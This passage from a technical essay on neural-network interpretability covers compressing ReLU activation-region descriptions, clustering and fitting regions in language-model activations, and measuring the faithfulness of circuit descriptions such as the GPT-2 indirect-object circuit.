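A short program can print the list, however long it is. The program contains the weights and runs through all $2^N$ possible patterns. For each pattern, it multiplies out the matrices to get the affine map and the inequalities, then uses linear programming to test whether any input satisfies the inequalities. If one does, the program prints the entry. Stargalla and colleagues use essentially this loop to show that a computer can count activation regions with a modest amount of memory, although the running time is exponential.

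A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and ten outputs has 79,510 weights and biases. Together with a page of code, they replace a list of $2^{100}$ regions without loss. We can look up one entry without decompressing the rest, because running the network on an input gives the pattern for that input's region.

This works because the entries are far from independent. In a network with one hidden layer, let $w_i$ be the incoming weights of unit $i$ and $v_i$ its outgoing weights. The matrix for a region is

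$$A = \sum_{i \text{ on}} v_i w_i^{\top},$$

with one term for each unit that is on. Crossing the border of unit $i$ adds or removes the single term $v_i w_i^{\top}$ and changes nothing else in the matrix. All $2^{100}$ matrices are sums of the same hundred terms.

A region list that is much longer than the weights can therefore always be compressed greatly. This does not make the network easier to understand, because the compressed form is just the weights we set out to explain.

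### Can anything exact be shorter than the weights?

A counting argument shows that, for most weight settings, the answer is no. Suppose the weights take $M$ bits, so there are $2^M$ possible settings. A description that saves more than $k$ bits has fewer than $M-k$ bits, and there are fewer than $2^{M-k}$ strings that short. Each string describes at most one setting. So whatever language we fix in advance, fewer than one setting in $2^k$ has a description that saves more than $k$ bits. For $k = 20$, this is fewer than one in a million. The network with 79,510 weights takes about 2.5 million bits at 32 bits per weight, so a saving of 20 bits is negligible.

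An exact description only has to reproduce the network's outputs, so it doesn't need to distinguish between weight settings that compute the same function. Reordering the 100 hidden units, for example, doesn't change the function, and ignoring which of the $100!$ orders is used saves about 525 bits. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the function either, which saves a few more bits per unit. These savings are tiny compared with 2.5 million bits, and they don't make the description easier to understand.

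The argument holds for any description language, readable or not. But it applies only to most settings of the weights, and trained weights are not a random sample of all settings, because they come from running a particular training program on particular data. Suppose a researcher generates the data with a ten-line script and trains a large network on it from a fixed random seed, on hardware that always rounds the same way. The script, training code and seed then reproduce every weight exactly, and they may be much shorter than the weights. Hardly anyone would accept them as an explanation of how the network works, so a description can be exact and short without being readable.

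No algorithm computes the length of the shortest program for an arbitrary string, so we cannot settle the question by measuring the shortest description of a given network. The claim that a trained network has no readable exact description shorter than its weights therefore remains a conjecture for each network. The best evidence for it comes from examining what would make such a description possible.

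With one hidden layer, we can see this in detail. Stargalla and colleagues sort the units into groups that share the same border. Two units share a border only if the weights and bias of one are an exact multiple of the other's. If $g$ is the input to one unit in a group, every other unit in the group receives $c_i g$ for some number $c_i$, and if $a_i$ are the outgoing weights, the whole group adds up to

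$$g\sum_{c_i<0} a_i c_i \;+\; \mathrm{ReLU}(g)\left(\sum_{c_i>0} a_i c_i - \sum_{c_i<0} a_i c_i\right).$$

A group of fifty units is therefore equivalent to a single ReLU plus an affine term. For example, the two units in the network that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ receive $g = x_1 - x_2$ and $-g$, so the formula reduces the network to $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g) - g$. If the first unit's weights are slightly off, at 1.02 and −0.97, the two units no longer merge. Trained weights almost never contain exact multiples by accident, so this method will usually remove nothing.

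### Ten tent maps

In deeper networks a whole layer can repeat. The tent map is the function

$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

on inputs from 0 to 1. It rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 over the second, so it folds the interval in half and stretches the result to its original length. It takes two units.

Stacking ten copies of this block, each taking the previous one's output as its input, gives a network with 20 units. Each copy doubles the number of pieces, so the network's graph is a zigzag with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ straight pieces. Neighbouring pieces have slopes 1,024 and −1,024, so no two merge, and there are as many activation regions (leaving out single points) as linear regions. Listing the pieces takes 1,024 slopes, 1,024 intercepts and the 1,023 breakpoints inside the interval, or 3,071 numbers. The network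 itself has 30 numbers, three per block. Because the blocks are identical, an exact program needs only 2, −4 and ½ and the instruction to apply the block ten times.

For the input 0.3, the program gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on, ending at 0.8 after the tenth block. In the list, 0.3 lies on the piece between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, where the formula is $308 - 1{,}024x$, which also gives 0.8.

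Now multiply each of the thirty numbers by its own random factor between 0.999999 and 1.000001. Within one block, an error of one part in a million in each number changes the output by at most about 0.000006. Each later block can at most double the error it receives, apart from a negligible amount, and adds its own. After ten blocks the total is at most

$$0.000006 \times (1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 512) = 0.000006 \times 1{,}023 \approx 0.0061.$$

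The old and new zigzags would be hard to tell apart on a plot of the whole interval. To see how a single change grows, suppose we change only the first block's 2, to 2.000002. On the input 0.3, the first block then returns 0.6000006 instead of 0.6. Nine doublings turn the extra 0.0000006 into a change of about 0.0003, so the final output is 0.7997 instead of 0.8.

The program with one repeated block no longer describes the disturbed network exactly. The slopes are now products of ten slightly different numbers, and the breakpoints no longer fall on multiples of 1/1,024. Some peaks overshoot 1 by about a millionth. The next block turns the overshoot into a small negative number, and the ReLU after that sets it to zero, which creates a few tiny extra pieces.

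| Description | Original network | After the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| List of pieces | Exact, 3,071 numbers | Exact, at least 3,071 numbers |
| Ten separate blocks | Exact, 30 numbers | Exact, 30 numbers |
| One block, repeated ten times | Exact, 3 numbers and a count | Off by at most about 0.0061 |

Rescaling the value that passes from one block to the next can absorb nine of the thirty numbers. An exact program must still include the other twenty-one, even though they don't help anyone understand what the network does, because random factors have no pattern that would let us leave them out. This is a small example of the counting argument.

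### Regularity that survives training

The disturbance broke the short program because each block had its own copy of the weights. If the ten blocks had shared one set of three weights, any change to those weights would have applied to all ten, and "apply this block ten times" would have stayed exact once the block was updated with the new weights. Some architectures share weights this way, and training cannot undo the sharing because it only adjusts the shared weights.

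*On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) derives region counts for networks that reuse weights across an image. Suppose a layer has three inputs in a row and three filters of width two. Each filter fits in two positions, which makes six units. The paper's formula gives 40 regions, both as the maximum and as the average over random weights. A fully connected layer of six units on the same inputs has at most 42. The convolutional layer has nearly as many regions with only nine weights and biases instead of 24, and this shorter description is exact whatever values training arrives at.

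Xiong and colleagues also cite a theorem by Matus Telgarsky showing that repetition can shorten a description much more. For every $n$, there is a network with on the order of $n^3$ layers, but a fixed width and a fixed number of parameters, that no network with on the order of $n$ layers can approximate unless its width grows like $2^n$. The repeated program is therefore far shorter than any shallow network that does the same job.

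In each of these cases, exact compression depends on an exact regularity, whether two coinciding borders, a repeated block or a filter applied at every position. The short description usually identifies a part, what it does and where the network uses it, which makes it a circuit description. Describing the tent maps' graph as a zigzag with 512 equal teeth is also short and exact, but it is not a circuit description because it leaves out how the network produces the teeth. It still replaces the separate entries in the region list with a single rule.

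Without exact regularity, a short description must lose some accuracy, whether it merges similar regions or ignores small differences between parts. For example, the circuit description "fold the interval ten times" matches the disturbed tent network's output to within 0.0061 at every input.

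## What is lost when regions are grouped so that people can read them?

A region list that is too long to read can be shortened in two ways. One is to leave regions out, as OpenBox does. The remaining entries are exact but no longer cover every input. The other is to merge regions and give each group a single formula. The list then covers every input, but it is exact only if the regions in each group already had the same formula. How much accuracy is lost depends on which regions are merged.

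### The cost of one merger

Two different affine maps agree on a flat surface at most. A single affine map therefore cannot match both of them on two regions that have volume. If we extend one region's map across the border of unit $i$ in a network with one hidden layer, the error is that unit's term,

$$v_i\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the unit's incoming weights and bias and $v_i$ its outgoing weights. The term is zero on the border and grows with distance from it. Ignoring the border is cheap if the unit's outgoing weights are small or if the inputs stay close to the border.

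Merging regions can introduce large errors, as it does in the two-unit network that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If we merge the two half-planes and fit one affine map to the whole square by least squares, the best fit is the constant ⅓. It is wrong by ⅔ at the corner (1, 0) and explains none of the variation in the output.

In the version whose first unit has the weights 1.02 and −0.97, we can merge two regions with little error. On the same square, that network has three regions, one of them the narrow wedge where both units are on. If we treat the second unit as off in the wedge, we can merge the wedge into the region next to it, which shortens the list from three entries to two. The error is then $x_2 - x_1$, which is never more than 0.049 inside the wedge.

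Many regions of trained networks appear to be mergeable with little loss of exactness. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gamba and others found in 2022 that many neighbouring regions of trained networks have similar affine maps, so a raw count of regions overstates how nonlinear the network is.

### Editing the network until it has fewer regions

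Plate and colleagues wanted fewer regions to speed up optimisation. Engineers often put a trained ReLU network inside a larger optimisation problem, for instance to choose the operating temperature of a chemical reactor. The solver needs an on/off variable for each unit, and its running time typically grows exponentially with the number of these variables. Plate and colleagues' method changes the network's weights so that some borders between regions disappear.

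The method runs the network on a large sample of inputs and records how each unit behaves. If a unit is on for at most 10% of the sample, the method lowers its bias until it is always off and then deletes it. A limit on the size of the shift protects units that matter a great deal when they do switch on. Next, the method looks for pairs of units in the same layer whose activations rise and fall together and whose on/off states nearly always agree. It deletes one unit of each pair and lets the other stand in for it, multiplied by

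$$\alpha = \frac{\langle h_i, h_j\rangle}{\|h_i\|^2},$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ list the two units' activations over the sample. This is an approximate version of the lossless merger of units that share a border. Finally, the method fixes units that are on for at least 90% of the sample so that they are always on. After each change it adjusts the next layer's biases to cancel the average error.

On a small random network, these steps reduced the number of regions from 107 to 44, and the outputs of the original and simplified networks still agreed closely ($R^2 = 0.998$, where 1 is perfect agreement). The trained networks were harder to simplify. Plate and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 25 units on a standard two-input test function. Averaged over five runs, the number of regions fell by 16%, from 6,717 to 5,670, while the mean absolute error against the true function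 rose from 0.023 to 0.101. Plate and colleagues attribute the poor average fit to individual networks for which the shared settings were too permissive.

This trade-off suited their purpose because it cut the solver's time from 147 seconds to 49, but it would not be worthwhile for a reader, since a list of 5,670 regions is no more readable than a list of 6,717. Training a smaller network from scratch to imitate the original gave fewer regions (4,321) and a lower error (0.035), but took about 765 seconds instead of three.

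The edited network is still a ReLU network, so it has its own exact partition, but that partition only approximately describes the original network.

### Clustering activation patterns

In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) aim for readability. They regard the exact partition as too fine to explain anything, because a trained network can have nearly one activation pattern per input. They cite earlier work, including *Unwrapping the Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto et al., 2020), for the observation that many regions are tiny or contain a single example.

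REALM starts from a deep network, the teacher, and trains a student with one wide hidden layer to imitate it. It then groups the student's activation patterns into $K$ clusters, called regimes. The centre of cluster $k$ is a list of numbers $\mu_{k,j}$, one for each hidden unit $j$. The distance from an input's pattern to that centre is

$$D_k(x) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\omega\sum_{j \text{ on}}(1-\mu_{k,j})^2 + \sum_{j \text{ off}}\mu_{k,j}^2\Big)$$

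for a student with $n$ hidden units. Since $\omega$ is greater than 1, a mismatch counts for more when the unit is on. Each regime gets its own linear model, and the prediction is a weighted average of these models,

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,e_k(x), \qquad \pi_k(x) = \frac{e^{-\beta D_k(x)}}{\sum_{i} e^{-\beta D_i(x)}}.$$

With a large $\beta$, nearly all the weight falls on the closest regime, so a reader can explain most predictions with one linear formula each. A separate linear classifier, the gate, is meant to predict an input's regime from its features, which gives the reader a reason the input belongs there.

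Cheng and colleagues report test scores for the teacher, the student and the final model, so we can see at which step accuracy is lost. They score predictions of rentals and house values by root-mean-square error (lower is better) and predictions of forest cover by AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Data set | Deep teacher | Shallow student | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals (error) | 89.5 | 90.4 | 142.3 |
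| California house values (error) | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.608 |
| Forest cover type (AUC) | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.963 |

Replacing the deep network with a shallow one reduced accuracy very little. Most of the loss came afterwards, when REALM replaced the shallow network's many regions with a few linear models. On bike rentals, that step raised the error by 57%. REALM still did better than the other regime-based methods in the comparison on all three data sets, and on handwritten digits it performed nearly as well as the original network.

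However, these scores compare predictions with the data, and a description of a network should match the network. Cheng and colleagues fit the linear models to the true labels rather than to the student's outputs, so a regime's formula is not an average of the formulas that held in the regions it replaced. The student even scored higher than its teacher on a set of flower photographs, so it must have disagreed with the teacher on some images. I would hesitate to call REALM a description of the original network, because it is a new, more readable model that takes its divisions from a copy of the original.

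The number of regimes also affects how much a reader gains. For California house values, Cheng and colleagues used 150 regimes, each with a formula in eight variables, and the formulas kept nearly all of their coefficients. The gate recovered these regimes with an AUC of only 0.738, so the explanation of why a district belongs to its regime is often wrong. For forest cover, they used 30 regimes, and the gate recovered them almost perfectly.

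Cheng and colleagues analyse the effect of more regimes in an idealised model where each regime has a linear score and the highest score wins. If random noise of size $\sigma$ disturbs the input, and the scores' coefficient vectors have length at most $B$, their bound guarantees something about the assignment only if the winner's lead exceeds

$$2\sigma B\sqrt{2\log(K-1)}.$$

Increasing the number of regimes from 5 to 150 nearly doubles the required lead. More regimes also leave fewer examples for fitting each formula. In the experiments, accuracy on house values and forest cover kept improving up to 200 regimes, but accuracy on bike rentals was best with 10.

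For images, the formulas are linear in features that the student's earlier layers compute, so a reader must interpret those features too. The regimes can be easy to recognise. Some contain handwritten digits of similar slant and thickness, and others contain photographs of dogs in similar poses. One regime contains both white dogs on blue backgrounds and bluish trucks. Images with similar activation patterns can evidently share a visual theme even when they belong to different classes.

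### Do neighbouring regions share a meaning?

REALM's clusters are useful to a reader only if inputs with similar activation patterns have something in common. Black and colleagues had studied this question in 2022 on InceptionV1 and GPT-2. They argued that adjacent regions differ in the state of a single unit and should therefore have similar affine maps, as long as no unit has unusually large weights. A network can therefore treat two inputs alike by mapping them to nearby regions. On this view, a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps.

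They drew three predictions from this:

- A direction with several unrelated meanings will pass through several groups of regions, each with one meaning.
- Borders will be denser between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class.
- A direction will keep its meaning as its activation grows or shrinks, until it crosses a dense band of borders.

To test the prediction about meanings, they collected activations from one layer of InceptionV1 and several layers of GPT-2 and clustered them with HDBSCAN, a standard algorithm. They then looked at the images or text in each cluster and judged most clusters to have a single meaning. Some clusters in InceptionV1 contained one kind of animal, and some in GPT-2's later layers corresponded to strings of DNA or to particular emotional states.

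Clustering the activation patterns of GPT-2 also worked. The researchers found this mildly surprising, since a pattern records only whether each unit is above or below its threshold. Their explanation is that a pattern still confines the activation to a small part of the space, so it preserves much of the information about the activation's size. One cluster in an early layer joined "http" and "https". Clusters in later layers grouped decimal points in numbers, spans of time, and different names for groups of patients in medical trials.

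I think this is weak evidence for regions as units of meaning. Any network that changes its output gradually will give similar inputs similar activations, and Black and colleagues note that this is why nearest-neighbour search works. A more direct test would take one direction that responds to unrelated things and check whether the inputs separate into meaningful groups along it. Black and colleagues came closest to running this test when they extracted 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2 and compared them with the clusters, but most of the directions already had a single meaning. They concluded that some feature directions hold across all the regions of a layer, as one would expect on the rival view.

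The test of border density used only InceptionV1. For each pair of images, Black and colleagues counted the units whose on/off state differed and divided the count by the distance between the two activation vectors. Without the division, images of different classes would have more borders between them because they are further apart. In the trained network, the density was lower within a class than between classes. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance ($t = -14.7$, $p \approx 4 \times 10^{-46}$). This difference grew towards the output, where a layer's features relate more to the class. An untrained copy of the network did not have lower density within classes.

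Such a small $p$-value is evidence that the difference exists, but not that it would help anyone read the network. If the average barely changes, a reader could not use border density to find the boundary between two classes. When Black and colleagues measured density along paths from one image's activation to another's, the trend was again relatively weak.

The prediction about scaling did worst. If borders mark where a direction stops meaning the same thing, the predicted class should change where borders are dense. Black and colleagues tested this by multiplying an image's activation in a hidden layer by larger and smaller numbers. Scaling up the activation for a cougar, for example, changed the predicted class to cheetah. When they scaled activations down towards zero, they found a dense band of borders about halfway to the origin. When they scaled activations up, borders became sparser,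 yet the class still changed often. They concluded that borders mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

The predicted class can change without crossing a region border, because each region's map includes a constant. Suppose that in one region the score for class A is $t + 5$ and the score for class B is $2t$, where $t$ is the scale of the activation. A scores higher at $t = 1$ (6 to 2), but B scores higher at $t = 6$ (12 to 11). The activation pattern is the same in both cases, but the constant 5 matters less as the activation grows. Knowing the region is therefore not enough to know the class, even though the region's formula gives both scores exactly.

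Black and colleagues considered the first two predictions supported and the third partly supported. They concluded that regions give a more complete description in some sense, but one that does not so far break down into features that a person can understand independently of one another. They were "not sure" whether the gains justify giving up directions that hold everywhere.

Clustering makes this problem worse because it puts each input in exactly one cluster. Suppose a layer represents ten independent yes-or-no properties of an image, such as whether it is sunny and whether it contains a duck. Ten directions can represent every combination, but it would take 1,024 clusters to distinguish them all, and a list of those clusters would not show that half of them contain sunny images. Black and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for directions among activation patterns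 instead of clusters, so that several could apply to the same input.

### Normalisation and untrained networks

When Black and colleagues published the study online, a reader objected that normalisation should make regions a poor way for a transformer to store meaning. A transformer rescales its running vector to a roughly fixed length each time a block takes it as input. This does no harm to meaning stored in directions, but if meaning is stored in regions, it can move a vector into the wrong one. The amount of rescaling also depends on everything the vector represents at that moment.

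Normalisation can make a unit's response to one feature depend on another. Suppose the first number in a two-number vector holds feature A, the second holds feature B, and normalisation divides the vector by its length. When A is 3 and B is absent, (3, 0) becomes (1, 0). When A is 3 and B is 4, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). A unit that switches on when the first number exceeds 0.8 is on in the first case and off in the second, although A has not changed. The direction for A is the same in both cases, but its size after normalisation differs.

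The authors replied that a bias towards directions seemed reasonable, and admitted they had not thought much about normalisation. They added that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions. For instance, if every border passes through the origin, each region extends outwards without limit, and lengthening or shortening a vector never takes it out of its region. They also argued that each layer is still nonlinear, so an explanation must account for the nonlinearity somewhere.

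The objector answered that the directions view does account for nonlinearity, because researchers interpret directions before and after each nonlinear step, and the circuit explains how the step turns one set of meaningful directions into another. The objector added that every ReLU network has regions, even one with random weights, so the existence of regions cannot show that they are the right units for interpretation.

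The density measurements partly address this last point. The untrained network showed neither the difference between within-class and between-class density nor the dense band near the origin, so training does seem to arrange the borders. But the comparison is flawed, since the untrained network gave the same output for every input, possibly because of its batch normalisation. Black and colleagues did not investigate the cause. The measurements also come from an image network whose normalisation uses fixed numbers after training, so they do not address the objection about transformers.

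### Regions fitted to a language model's activations

More recent work on language models keeps the idea of regions but drops the connection with activation patterns. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model where a language model's activations tend to lie. They use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model in which the data form many overlapping clouds, each stretched along a few directions of its own. An activation $x$ from cloud $k$ has the form

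$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the cloud, the columns of $W_k$ are the directions along which it stretches, $z$ says how far $x$ lies along each of them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The fitting procedure adjusts all of these, along with the share of activations in each cloud, to make the observed activations as probable as possible. It can then calculate the probability that a given activation came from each cloud.

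Shafran and colleagues fitted such mixtures to two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and two of Gemma-2-2B. Each fit used 100 million activations and had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clouds, each with ten directions.

These clouds are not the model's exact regions. The procedure does not use the weights or information about which units are on, and the model need not compute a single affine map within a cloud. Two activations in one cloud may switch on different units in the next layer. The clouds also depend on the text that supplied the activations and on how many clouds the researchers chose. Exact regions do not depend on either, and neither do the Laguerre cells into which a model's last layer divides its inputs. A mixture summarizes the data that pass through a layer and reconstructs each activation only approximately.

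The clouds are much easier to read than activation patterns. Some are narrow, such as one centred on the word "National", in which one direction leads towards sports leagues and another towards committees and congresses. Others cover a broad theme such as film genres. Neighbouring clouds often share a theme. With a language model as judge, 61% of 670 clouds shared one with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. A concept like emotion may therefore be spread over several clouds, which the reader has to group again.

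The main comparison is with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and represent each activation as a sum of a few of them. Shafran and colleagues estimated how much of each decomposition a person could interpret, weighting every part by its size. The mixtures scored 0.96 and the autoencoders 0.29, but the two scores come from different tests. Human annotators judged whether the examples nearest to a position within a cloud shared a concept that distant ones lacked, while a language model judged whether an existing written description of an autoencoder's direction fitted the text. A poor description would therefore lower the autoencoder's score even if the direction had a clear meaning.

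The localisation test gives firmer evidence because it depends on the model's behaviour. Each method must find the part of an activation that carries a specific piece of information, such as the continent of a named place. The researchers then intervene on that part and check whether the model's answers change as they should. In one task, the information is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The scores below are accuracies in percent and include DAS, a leading supervised method, for comparison.

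| Information | Gemma: autoencoder | Gemma: mixture | Gemma: DAS | Llama: autoencoder | Llama: mixture | Llama: DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat the autoencoders on all eight tasks, by 4 to 15 points. For this test, Shafran and colleagues fitted the mixtures to the benchmark's own training prompts, which may have given them some advantage. On Gemma, the centres alone were enough for continent, language and country. For the position of the answer, using only the centres cut accuracy from 80% to 39%. Recording only which cloud an activation belongs to therefore loses information that the model uses, and the directions within the cloud recover some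 of it.

In the steering test, Shafran and colleagues tried to make the models write about a chosen concept. They steered with the mixtures by moving an activation part of the way towards a cloud's centre, and with the autoencoders by adding a multiple of a direction. A language model rated the text for fluency and for how well it matched the concept. The mixtures' median score was roughly double the autoencoders' on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, although the mixtures did less well in the earlier of the two Llama layers tested. Larger mixtures were not consistently better. ReFT-r1, which learns its directions from labelled examples, did better than either method, and so did telling the model in the prompt what to write about.

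## How faithful are circuit descriptions, and where do they fail?

Grouping regions makes a partition description shorter but less accurate. Circuit descriptions involve a similar tradeoff because they keep only some of a network's parts. To build one, researchers choose a task and a metric for it, then rank the parts by how much ablating each one changes the metric. They keep the highest-ranked parts, replace the activations of all the others, and compare the outputs with those of the intact network. The measured faithfulness depends on each of these choices, including some that seem minor.

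### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known early example comes from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". They scored the model by its logit difference, the right name's pre-softmax score minus the other name's. GPT-2 small's average difference is 3.56, and it gives the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

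The parts in this circuit are attention heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, with several working in parallel in each attention block. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that matter. They ran the model on a task sentence but replaced one head's output, only along the direct route to the final scores, with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, that head was helping to supply the answer. They then worked backwards from the output, using the same method to find heads that influence the ones already found.

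The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred before. Four others use this to stop the "name mover" heads from attending to "John", so the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two heads lower the score of the right answer, and eight serve as backups. In words, the circuit finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other.

Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left all the feed-forward blocks in place. If every feed-forward block after the first is removed, the model cannot do the task. They therefore tested 26 heads plus all the feed-forward blocks, a large part of the model that the description does not explain.

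### Three scores for one circuit

Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is ablated. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria.

- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ of parts in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should still agree after both lose the same parts.
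- **Minimality:** for every part $v$ in the circuit, there should be a set $K$ of other parts for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Suppose a model has two parts, A and B, that do the same job. Either one is enough for a logit difference of 4, and with neither the difference is 0. The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing A lowers the circuit's logit difference to 0 while the model's stays at 4. The circuit {A, B} is complete. Removing only A from it changes nothing, but A still passes the minimality test, because the test lets us remove B first, and removing A then lowers the difference by 4.

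The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the logit difference. Its heads form more than 67 million subsets, too many to test them all for completeness. Wang and colleagues found only small gaps when they removed random subsets or whole groups of similar heads. But when they searched for the most damaging subsets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test, although some changed the score by only about 1%.

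A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the answer, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. This was smaller than the full circuit's gap, presumably because the omitted heads push in both directions and their effects partly cancel. But the simpler circuit did worse on the completeness tests with random subsets and groups, so a researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have chosen a circuit with known parts missing.

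### What replaces a missing part

Wang and colleagues first replaced the outputs of heads left out of the circuit with zero and got noisy results, possibly because later parts of the network rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They then used average outputs, taken over sentences with the same grammar but three different names. Averaging over the task's own sentences would have removed too little information. One name occurs twice in each of those sentences, so the average output of a head that detects repetition would still show that a name was repeated.

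Another option is to use the part's activation on a prompt with a different answer. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, did this for the same task by swapping the two names. For a circuit with $k$ connections, the faithfulness score is

$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})},$$

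where $Y$ is the logit difference, "clean" is the intact run and "corrupt" is the run in which every connection carries its value from the swapped prompt.

The formula alone can change the score, so percentages from Wang and colleagues' measure and Elimadi's cannot be compared directly. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.56 and swapping the names exactly reverses it, to −3.56. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.10 then scores 87% on Wang and colleagues' measure and 94% on Elimadi's. A circuit that favors neither name, with a logit difference of 0, scores 0% on the first and 50% on the second.

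### A circuit that outscores its model

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applied the same kind of test to newer and larger models, studying how they learn arbitrary labels from a prompt. For example, the prompt might label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", then ask for the label of a new sentence. The main model was Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads.

In Gao and Gao's account, about twenty heads write the class of each example sentence into the vector of the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads compare the new sentence's class with the stored ones and copy the matching label. About two dozen "brake" heads push the output away from whichever label came last. They score the model by its margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of one nat means the right label is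 about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one.

The margin has an exact decomposition. The model's final vector is the sum of the last token's embedding $e$ (its starting vector), the head outputs $a_i$ and the feed-forward outputs $m_l$, so

$$\text{margin} = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w \cdot e + \sum_i w \cdot a_i + \sum_l w \cdot m_l\Big),$$

where $w$ is the direction that separates the two labels in the last layer and $\rho$ is the size of the final vector, which normalisation divides by. Measured contributions added up to the model's own margin with an average error of less than 0.05 nats.

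Gao and Gao call this "an accounting identity" and say that it does not test faithfulness. The equation would hold equally well for a model with random weights. It also takes $\rho$ from the run it describes, much as Golden's method does with its frozen values. It assigns each contribution to the last part that wrote it. For example, the attention heads in Qwen's last six layers contributed 0.66 nats of a 0.68-nat margin, but they were mostly passing on what the readers had collected in earlier layers.

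To test faithfulness, Gao and Gao kept the named heads and replaced the outputs of all the other heads, but only at the last position in the prompt. The rest of the prompt ran through the intact model, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

The test did not distinguish the named heads from a random set when the replacement values were averaged over ordinary text. On rare-word labels such as "zorp", the margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79 when only the named heads were kept, to −0.83 with a random set of the same size and to −0.82 with no heads kept. Gao and Gao explain that these averages put the model in a state that its late layers had never processed. The test separated the sets only when the replacements came from similar prompts with the same two labels. The table gives the margins, in nats, when each replaced head takes its output from another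 such prompt.

| Heads kept at the last position | Symbol labels (such as "foo") | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao report that the 79-head circuit keeps about 60% of the margin. Individual figures range from 49% to 77%, depending on the labels and on whether the replacements are averages or outputs from a single prompt. An earlier version of the test took the replacement from the same prompt with a different pair of labels. This made the 79 heads appear to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats on symbol labels, when they actually fell short by 0.28.

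The 189-head circuit outscores the model, with more than twice its margin, because most of the late heads it omits reduce the margin. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, since the rest of those layers adds nothing to the right answer.

That is a weaker claim than faithfulness as Wang and colleagues define it, which also counts overshooting as an error. On symbol labels, the 189-head circuit misses the intact model's margin by 0.89 nats, while keeping no heads misses it by only 0.69. On rare-word labels, the errors are 1.26 and 0.95 nats. The 189 heads are enough to do the task, but they poorly describe how strongly the model prefers its answer.

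More careful selection would still leave a circuit with many heads. Ablating any single head lowered the margin by at most 0.14 nats, but ablating twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74, while ablating twenty random heads made almost no difference. Gao and Gao found that no head writes more than 0.2 nats of the answer directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Ablating seventeen readers hurt the model on rare-word labels, and amplifying three other readers fourfold recovered only about half of what it lost. The verbal description is short because it names groups of heads, but the circuit contains 189 heads.

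### How size depends on the required accuracy

Elimadi's experiment measures how quickly circuits grow as the faithfulness target rises. It compares two versions of GPT-2 small trained further on the same text, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training, which makes small harmful changes to the token vectors so that the model learns to resist them. Both still chose the right name on more than 99% of the indirect-object prompts.

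Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections between heads and feed-forward blocks by estimated effect, then kept more and more of them until the circuit reached each target.

| Faithfulness target | Connections needed, ordinary training | Connections needed, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

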